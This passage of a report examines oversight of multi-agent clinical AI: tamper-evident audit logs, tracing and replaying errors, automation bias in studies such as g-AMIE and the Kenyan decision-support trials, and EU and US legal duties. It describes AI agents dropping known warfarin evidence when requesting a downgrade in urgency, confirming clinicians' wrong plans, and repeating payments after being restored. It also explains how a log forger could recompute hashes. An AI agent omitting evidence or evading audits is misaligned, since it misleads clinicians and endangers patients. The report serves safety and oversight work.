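The developers tested triage on 1,000 past emergency visits, using patient narratives they had generated from discharge notes. TriAgent identified 85.0% of critical cases, compared with at most 14.7% for two simpler systems that used the same language model. But TriAgent's triage level came from a separate classifier trained on 415,423 emergency visits. The simpler systems had no such classifier, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether using several agents helps. Nobody tested whether a reviewer could use the log's handoff records to find an error.

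A missing log field limited one of the paper's analyses. A critique agent sent 38.2% of 395 closely logged cases back for more work. Of the cases sent back, 20% ended with at least one proposed action excluded on safety grounds, compared with 11% of the others. The difference could mean that the critique agent found real dangers, or only that it sent back the harder cases. The system had not saved the plan from before each revision, so the developers could not compare it with the revised version.

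### The entries for one override

The following invented entries cover the override for the patient on warfarin, from the triage agent's conclusion to the change in urgency.

| Entry | Time | Event | Content | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 14:10 | Output | Triage agent sets urgency: unset → "now, possible bleed" | N1, M2 |
| 102 | 14:30 | Request rejected | Diagnosis agent proposes "now" → "routine"; no source contradicts the triage conclusion | N1, M2, 101 |
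| 103 | 14:50 | New data | Blood result L3: INR 3.8 | Laboratory |
| 104 | 15:25 | New data | Scan report R7: "No intracranial haemorrhage" | Radiology |
| 105 | 15:40 | Request held | Diagnosis agent proposes "now" → "today", with observation | N1, M2, L3, R7, 101 |
| 106 | 15:44 | Display | Dr A opens the request; the screen shows both conclusions, R7, M2 and L3 | 101, 105 |
| 107 | 15:48 | Approval | Dr A accepts the request | 106 |
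| 108 | 15:48 | Change | Code sets urgency: "now" → "today" | 105, 107 |

Entry 102 is worth keeping even though the request failed, because it shows that the medication list, M2, was in the agent's input. The agent had the information about warfarin and left it out, which requires a different fix than if the list had never reached the agent.

Each line of the table stands for a longer record. In full, entry 105 might read:

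```
entry:          105
time:           15:40:12
event:          override_request
agent:          diagnosis
model:          model D, version 4.2
prompt:         diagnosis prompt, version 17
inputs:         N1 v1, M2 v1, L3 v1, R7 v1, entry 101
value_before:   now
value_proposed: today, with observation
full_output:    file 105-a
reason_type:    new evidence
evidence_for:   R7, "No intracranial haemorrhage"
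evidence_against: M2 (warfarin), L3 (INR 3.8), delayed bleed
rule:           U3 v2, only a clinician may lower urgency
check_result:   complete; held for clinician
review_if:      drowsiness, vomiting or new weakness
previous_hash:  9c41...
hash:           e07b...
```

The version numbers after the inputs matter because hospitals correct their records. If the radiologist later amends R7, the log still points to the version that the agent and Dr A read.

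### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage allows entries to be added but not changed or deleted. Anyone correcting an entry adds a new one that refers to it, so both versions remain. An administrator with enough access could still replace the whole store, but a hash chain helps expose this.

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a quite different one. In a hash chain, each code also depends on the one before it:

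hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If somebody changes "now" to "today" in entry 101, the entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 102. The forger could hide the change by recalculating every hash from 101 onwards. The hospital should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an organisation that the log's administrators do not control. This outside copy would expose any later change to the entries it covers, including the deletion of the most recent ones. If the hospital sends a copy every hour, a forger would have at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

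A valid chain shows that the entries have not changed since the last outside copy, but not that they were true. If the diagnosis agent misquoted the scan report, the chain preserves the misquotation. An override that the orchestrator never logged leaves no gap in the numbering. Entry 107 shows only that somebody used Dr A's login to approve the request. Even if that was Dr A, they may not have read the report.

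### Tracing a bad result to its first error

To find where an error began, a reviewer starts from the bad result and follows the links between log entries backwards. At each entry, the reviewer checks the agent's output against the input it received. If the input was already wrong, the reviewer moves to the entry that supplied it.

Suppose a scan shows a bleed, but the treatment plan fails to reverse the patient's warfarin. The planning agent had received a summary that read "no blood thinners". That phrase came from a note by the triage agent, whose input included a medication list with warfarin on it. The triage agent's note was therefore the first error. The reviewer can follow the links forwards from the note to find every other conclusion that relied on it.

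Wang and colleagues measured how far errors travel in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems that answered questions or wrote software. A language model read each run in full and marked where the first error that led to the failure entered, where the run reused the wrong information, and where the failure became visible. It marked a median of five reuses between the first error and the visible failure, with a range of 2 to 8. A run can take many steps between one reuse and the next. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median distance was 5.5 steps and the longest was 126.

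Errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run. For the same 88 runs, people had already marked the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step the model identified as the error's origin matched the decisive step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. Where it came earlier, the plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it.

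In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so a reviewer who stopped at the first error would leave the second one uncorrected.

In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response in any run fully removed the wrong information. The sample contains only failed runs, so the results describe failures well but cannot show how often agents notice and repair errors. Wang and colleagues compared the model's annotations with the earlier labels but had no other human check of them.

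### Replaying a case with one input changed

Tracing shows which information an agent received, but not whether the agent used it. To test whether an item affected the output, a reviewer can restore the agent's stored input, remove or replace that item, and run the agent again. For example, hiding the triage note from the diagnosis agent would test for answer substitution in the same way as the hidden condition in the experiment by Gong and colleagues.

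Bao and colleagues built Decision2Care to make this kind of replay quick. It uses one decision model and a controlling program rather than a chain of agents. The model gives a probability for every option on a fixed list, such as possible diagnoses or next tests, and the program applies fixed rules to choose an action. For each decision, the system logs the question, the patient data it used, the probabilities and the rule. A reviewer can see, for instance, that the probability of a blood clot in one patient's lungs rose from 0.45 to 0.96 after a chest scan.

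Decision2Care correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, in a median of 2.2 seconds each. In the run that the researchers audited, it kept the 269 diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.70 and marked the rest for a clinician. Four of the 269 were wrong. In each of the four, confidence had risen from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85 when a single imaging report arrived.

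The researchers then removed the reports from that type of imaging and scored the diagnosis again. This corrected three of the four. The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but an ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system had ordered no test of pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added the enzyme result from the hospital record, the diagnosis stayed wrong but the confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

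Four cases are too few to show how often one report causes a confident error, but a larger test supports the method. Removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points in the 303 cases that had them, while removing routine blood tests, examination findings or vital signs changed it by at most 1.3 points. The diagnosis therefore depended on particular sources, and missing information did not always make it worse.

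These tests kept the rest of the completed record fixed, but a system that had never received a report might have ordered another test. Bao and colleagues therefore also reran whole cases with the decisive results replaced by normal ones. Accuracy fell to 22.2%, and the share of diagnoses that the system kept fell from 49.7% to 4.2%. About one in six of the diagnoses it still kept was wrong. Full replays are also limited because the agent may request a test that the patient never had. Only 15% of Decision2Care's requests for MRI scans had a report on record.

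A replay can also miss a cause when several inputs support the same conclusion, which may have happened when Bolla and colleagues deleted concepts from exam questions. To find the cause, the reviewer would have to remove several inputs together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten inputs, there are 10 ways to remove one, 45 ways to remove two, and 1,023 possible combinations in all.

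### When the same input gives a different answer

Language models can give different answers to the same input. TriAgent processed the same 1,000 cases three times, with the model's randomness setting at zero. The decision to send a patient straight to emergency care was the same all three times in 93.3% of cases, but the exact triage level was the same in only 50%. The classifier that set the level always gave the same result for the same input, but its input varied because a language model first put the patient's main complaint into words.

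A single replay with a different result therefore proves little. If the diagnosis agent asks to lower the urgency in 3 of 5 replays with the scan report and in 1 of 5 without it, chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.52 in an exact two-sided test). A difference between 12 of 20 and 4 of 20 would be less likely to arise by chance (p = 0.02). Decision2Care's results varied less than in this example. Repeating its treatment questions on unchanged data moved the probability by 0.012 on average, and 73 of 3,875 decisions in favour of a treatment fell below the threshold.

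The log must keep the original outputs, since a replay may never reproduce them and a provider may withdraw the model. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep the exact version. In Decision2Care, Bao and colleagues tried two such models, which reached 85.9% and 87.2% accuracy, so running a model locally need not reduce accuracy much.

Replays should run in a separate copy of the system that uses stored results instead of calling live tools. Wang and colleagues cite work in which agents, after being restored from a saved state, repeated actions they had already taken, including payments. During a replay, a clinical agent with access to live tools could order the same drug a second time.

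### Measuring harmful and corrective overrides

Calculating the harmful override rate, h, and the corrective override rate, c, requires a record of every overturned conclusion across runs. It also requires a reference diagnosis, which usually becomes available after the run.

In the earlier example, the reviewer overturned 45 of 900 right conclusions and corrected 30 of 100 wrong ones. Without reference diagnoses in the log, an auditor could count the 75 overrides but not tell which were correct. An auditor who had the reference diagnoses but not the overturned conclusions would know only that 885 final answers were right.

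Checking only the overrides is not enough either, because the denominators include the conclusions that the reviewer kept. A hospital can reduce the work by sampling. It could check all 75 overrides and a random 185 of the 925 conclusions that the reviewer kept, so that each sampled case stands for five. If 171 of the sample are right and 14 are wrong, the estimates are

h = 45/(45 + 171 × 5) = 5%

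c = 30/(30 + 14 × 5) = 30%

This requires 260 checks instead of 1,000, but it makes the estimate of c less precise. With only 14 wrong conclusions in the sample, the true value of c could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 45%.

Decision2Care's stored probabilities allow a similar calculation, although the changes came from new test results, not a second agent. The correct disease ranked first in 71.4% of cases using the patient's history alone and in 93.3% after the tests. Of the 546 cases, an average of 123.8 per run changed from wrong to right and 4.0 from right to wrong, so c was about 79% and h about 1%. An agent that only rereads the same evidence is unlikely to achieve rates this good.

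Reference diagnoses also have faults. One of Decision2Care's four confident errors came from a scan taken the day after a gallbladder operation. The system diagnosed the bleeding described in the report, while the hospital had recorded the inflamed gallbladder that led to the operation. The study's rule counted the system's answer as wrong, although the system had not misread the scan.

Missing outcomes can also make h look too low. If an override sends a patient home with a bleed, she may go to another hospital or die without a scan, and the first hospital may never learn that the override was harmful. Cases without a known outcome should therefore form a separate group and not count as correct.

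Hindsight can make a sound judgement look wrong. If the scan is clear, "scan now" may still have been the right judgement, because the patient's age, fall and warfarin use justified it at the time. Clinicians should therefore judge conclusions about urgency from the data in the log, without knowing what happened later.

### Privacy and storage

A log with complete inputs and outputs is a second copy of the patient's record, and it documents how individual clinicians work. Few people should have access to the log, and the system should record each time someone reads it. A hospital that sends log entries to an outside model for replay or analysis is sharing patient data again.

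Hash chains make deletion difficult, because removing a patient's data from an old entry breaks the chain. The hospital can instead store the data elsewhere and put only a reference and a hash of the data in the log. It can then delete the data and leave the chain intact. But a plain hash is not safe for short values. Someone who suspects that an entry holds an INR could calculate the hash of every value from 0.5 to 15 and look for a match. To prevent this, the hospital can add a long random number to the data before calculating the hash, and delete that number together with the data.

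The text in an audit log takes up little space. TriAgent used about 54,000 tokens per case, or roughly 0.2 megabytes at four characters per token. A service with 1,000 such cases a day would produce about 80 gigabytes a year. Scans are much larger, so the log should link to a fixed version of each scan in the hospital's image archive instead of storing a copy.

### Logs that nobody reads

Logs take much more effort to read than to store. Those 54,000 tokens are about 40,000 words, or nearly three hours of reading for one case, although much of the text would be repeated context. Decision2Care answers an average of 233 questions per case. No clinician will routinely read records this long, and recording an error does not reduce the harm it does if nobody reads the log.

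Hospitals therefore need to decide in advance which cases a person will review. These should include every override that lowered the urgency of a patient who later deteriorated, and a random sample of the rest, including cases in which all the agents agreed. An automated auditor like MedAgentAudit's could suggest others, but its false alarms would take up reviewers' time. The reviewer should start with a one-page summary showing the overturned conclusion, its replacement, the evidence for each and the approval, and open the full entries only when something looks wrong.

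A named person also needs the authority to act on the findings. If the reviews show that the diagnosis agent keeps leaving warfarin out of its evidence against a change, that person should be able that same day to withdraw the agent's permission to request downgrades.

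## Clinician review and legal duties

An incident investigator can spend hours in the audit log, but a clinician approving an override may have only a few minutes. In that time, the clinician must learn what the earlier agent concluded, what the later agent proposes to change, which evidence is decisive and whether any agent still disagrees.

### What the clinician needs to see

The request at 15:40 would lower the invented warfarin patient's urgency from "now" to "today, with observation". Suppose the medication-safety agent objects because a bleed can still appear after a clear scan. The system could present the request in two ways.

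| | Single agreed recommendation | Override view |
|---|---|---|
| Original conclusion | Missing | Triage agent, 14:10: "now, possible bleed" |
| Change | "Urgency: today, with observation" | "Now" → "today, with observation", at the diagnosis agent's request |
| Decisive evidence | "Scan clear" | Full scan report, warfarin and an INR of 3.8, with links to the original entries |
| Remaining dissent | Missing | Medication-safety agent: keep at "now", risk of a delayed bleed |
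| Choices | Approve or reject | Approve, keep at "now", change the plan or examine the patient first |

A careful clinician could sign the first display without learning that the patient takes an anticoagulant, even though nothing in it is false. The second display takes longer to read, but it shows the clinician that the main question is whether one clear scan is enough for a patient whose blood clots this slowly.

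Agreement between agents can also make a recommendation look safer than it is. In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 articles, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) list among the main concerns that clinicians may defer to agents that agree and reason confidently, instead of using their own judgement. A line such as "four agents agree" should therefore not appear as evidence unless the agents reached their conclusions independently.

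The override view is best kept for changes to urgency, diagnosis or treatment, because clinicians would soon stop reading it if it appeared for every small change of wording. The doctors who tested Tiered Agentic Oversight saw a flowchart of the agents' ratings, but neither that test nor the trials described below compared such a display with a plain recommendation. The case for the override view therefore rests on what a reviewer can check with it, not on a measured benefit.

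### Guardrailed AMIE

Google's g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE) interviews patients but leaves individual medical advice to a supervising physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines such advice as a patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation about tests, treatment or other care.

Three agents built on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash divide the work. A dialogue agent takes the history, tests its provisional diagnoses with further questions and asks the patient to confirm a summary. A guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, making up to three attempts. The third agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. The physician later sees the transcript, note and draft side by side on one screen. The physician can edit the note and draft, and then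 either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician can check the note against the transcript. In one case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note would have had no reason to question it. However, the screen has no place for disagreements between agents, and the physician receives one assessment written by one agent.

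Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 constructed scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same ban on giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. More experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing who had taken the history, and another group of physicians rated the results.

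| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first (automated rating) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favourable rating of overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
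| Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

In g-AMIE's cases, the reviewing physicians' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 4 of 60 scenarios and lowered it in 13, so approval by an experienced physician did not guarantee a better diagnosis. This fits a first answer that is usually good, because edits then have more chances to make it worse than to improve it. The result may also be partly a statistical effect, because unusually good notes tend to look more ordinary after any change. The reviewers and the raters may also have wanted different things from a note. The physicians did reliably correct invented details, and their edits improved the follow-up plans.

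Each review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. But Stutz and Harris (2025) report in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that physicians found reviewing mentally demanding, and that g-AMIE's longer notes took more time to review. The study design also favoured the software over the clinicians, since none of them had trained for this unusual way of working and real consultations are rarely typed. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the model is now old.

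### How far wrong advice misleads physicians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

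Physicians offered the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

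The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice in three cases rather than from following bad advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a comparison without AI. In that simulation, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

Experienced clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but not reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to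 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence radiologists but doesn't measure how often this causes harm in practice.

### The 67 harmful recommendations in Kenya

Chen and colleagues cite a finding from routine care that 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. The finding comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. The system used a single model, GPT-4o, rather than a chain of agents. Staff could press a button in the patient's record to send it their notes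 and receive comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

The researchers drew a random sample of these consultations, balanced by age, and trained physicians reviewed 1,469 of them. The reviewers compared the clinician's first notes, the model's response and the final notes. They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations, 37 of major and 78 of minor concern. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice in 67 of these cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

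Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. There was a safety concern in the first notes of 547 consultations, and the tool helped remove the risk fully in 67 of these and partly in 51, or 22% in all.

Their later audit suggests another explanation. In many of the cases of major concern, the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas adopting helpful advice usually meant changing something. In 62% of all consultations, the tool led to no change. At least some of the gap between 58% and 22% may therefore reflect clinicians leaving their notes unchanged. That is still a failure of review, because the tool confirmed a mistake it could have caught, but it differs from persuading a clinician to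 abandon a sound plan.

The study had no control group, and judgements of harm varied between reviewers. A single reviewer supplied 10 of the 37 major concerns.

Later studies in the same clinics used a version that produced alerts automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits and reports fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment among clinicians who had the tool. No patient safety report described advice that actively caused harm, but such reports include only harm that staff notice.

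A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). In the trial, 52 clinical officers worked with the tool and 51 without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial does not establish a benefit and makes a large one unlikely.

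An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's most serious alerts and rated only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, so nearly all of those responses must have concerned advice it did not consider unsafe. An interface designed only to make clinicians more sceptical could make this problem worse. Clinicians need help telling good advice from bad, so the screen should show the decisive evidence.

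### Why a signature is weak protection

In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, during which the clinical officer had to question and examine the patient, write the notes and deal with any alert. A reviewer with so little time can read a recommendation but often cannot work out the reasons for it.

Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 requests to lower a patient's urgency, and 50 of them are wrong. The clinician catches 40 of these with enough time and the original data, but only 10 with half a minute and a one-line summary, so the number of unsafe changes that take effect rises from 10 to 40. In both cases, the log contains 1,000 decisions by an authorised person.

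Lack of access to the source data is harder to overcome than lack of time. If the summary wrongly reads "no blood thinners" and has no link to the medication list, a clinician will not find the error even after an hour of study. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to check. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations, which is another reason to provide links to the source data rather than longer explanations.

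Reviewers also have trouble noticing what is missing. Chen and colleagues note that omissions account for most of the severe harm in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of AI recommendations for medical consultations. When clinicians sign a plan, they confirm the text on the screen, which does not include an omitted scan. For high-risk complaints, the screen could list the expected urgent actions and mark any missing from the plan.

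The options available to the reviewer also matter. The physicians who supervised g-AMIE wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case and to contact the patient directly. Being able only to approve or reject is especially limiting when a rejected case returns to the same agents, because rejection alone hardly helped the systems in the ClinTraj audit.

Hospitals can calculate whether reviewers have enough time to do the job properly. If 60 requests arrive each day and each takes four minutes to review, reviewers need four hours a day. A hospital that has set aside one hour will get signatures without much review. It should either provide more time or leave the higher urgency in place for cases that nobody has examined. It can also test reviewers by adding requests known to be wrong to a training version of the queue and counting how many they catch.

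### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its main duties on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, such as hospitals, who use it. The duties below apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for triaging emergency patients and AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale.

| Article | Who | Duty |
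|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime, including those that help to identify risks |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
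| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

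The Act's six-month minimum retention period is short for clinical work, because a patient may complain, or a court may ask for records, years after a decision. Other laws on medical records and data protection may set different periods, so a hospital should not treat the minimum as permission to delete everything once it has passed.

The duties apply to the AI system as a whole. A company that sells four agents and an orchestrator as one product has to meet the requirements for the whole product, not only for the final screen. The Act has no rule about when one agent may override another, and it does not require an agent to justify an override before it takes effect. But a provider could find it hard to argue that its logs help identify risks if they omit a change from "urgent" to "routine". Article 14 also supports the override view, because a clinician cannot sensibly reverse a change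 that the screen hides.

Chen and colleagues point out that a legal requirement for human oversight can give false comfort if nobody has designed an effective way for the overseer to intervene. A hospital could appoint a trained physician, give that physician a reject button and still have little protection.

### Independent review under US law

In the United States, the first legal question is whether decision-support software is exempt from medical-device regulation. The exemption criterion most relevant to overrides is independent review by a health professional.

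For such a review, FDA's 2026 guidance recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended use, the inputs, the underlying logic and the evidence for that logic in terms the professional can understand. The software should also present the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. For the patient on warfarin, a general description of the four agents would not be enough if the screen omitted her medication.

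The guidance does not exempt software for time-critical decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that decides whether a possible brain bleed needs an immediate scan is therefore probably not exempt. Software that analyses the scan image is also not exempt, but software that uses the radiologist's written report could be. A product that fails a criterion can still be legal, but the rules for medical devices apply to it.

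FDA has relaxed its position on software that offers only one recommendation. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy does not justify hiding a disagreement between agents, because an unresolved dispute about urgency suggests that more than one option may be reasonable.

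The test applies to a software function and its intended use, not to each agent inside it. As in the EU, no rule addresses overrides between agents. But if a later agent has discarded a warning and the screen shows only the result, the clinician probably cannot review the basis of the recommendation. FDA guidance of this kind describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind courts. Meeting it does not settle who is liable when a patient is harmed.

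### Who answers for a wrong override

Vedadi and colleagues leave accountability with the supervising physician, based on how senior clinicians already oversee other staff. This gives the patient an identifiable, licensed person who must answer for the decision. The arrangement is fair only if that person had the power and the information to decide differently, and a physician who signs a summary that omits the patient's warfarin had neither.

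Xie and colleagues describe a harder problem, in which no single person or company fully controls or understands what a group of agents produces. They warn of "responsibility gaps" and cite research in which people tended to hold humans responsible for failures but credit the whole system with successes. The remedies they collect include secure logs and formal agreements that divide responsibility in advance between developers, hospitals and clinical users. Their review covers ethical arguments and proposals, not court decisions, and liability law differs between countries.

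The gap in responsibility may be smaller than this suggests. Someone is still responsible for an untraceable error, because people chose to connect the agents and to use them on patients. One option is to make the provider liable to the patient for the whole pipeline and let the companies involved settle their shares afterwards. The patient would then not have to prove which agent failed. Developers could object that this makes them pay for a hospital's poor data or a clinician's careless approval.

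Dividing responsibility by control answers part of that objection. Suppose the doctor approves the lower urgency for the patient on warfarin, and the patient later has a bleed. If the software left the warfarin off the screen, the developer is mainly at fault. If the hospital had not connected its medication records, or had given the doctor 200 requests to review in one shift, the hospital bears much of the fault. If the screen showed the scan report, the warfarin, the INR and the objection, and the doctor had time to read them, the doctor should answer for the decision, though it may still have been a reasonable judgement with a bad outcome.

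The division of duties is less clear when a hospital buys a triage agent from one company and a diagnosis agent from another and connects them itself, because neither company has tested the handoff between them. Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own system into service under its own name, can take on the duties of a provider. A hospital that connects agents this way should therefore settle in its contracts who tests the handoff, who keeps each agent's logs, and who can switch off an agent's ability to override the other.
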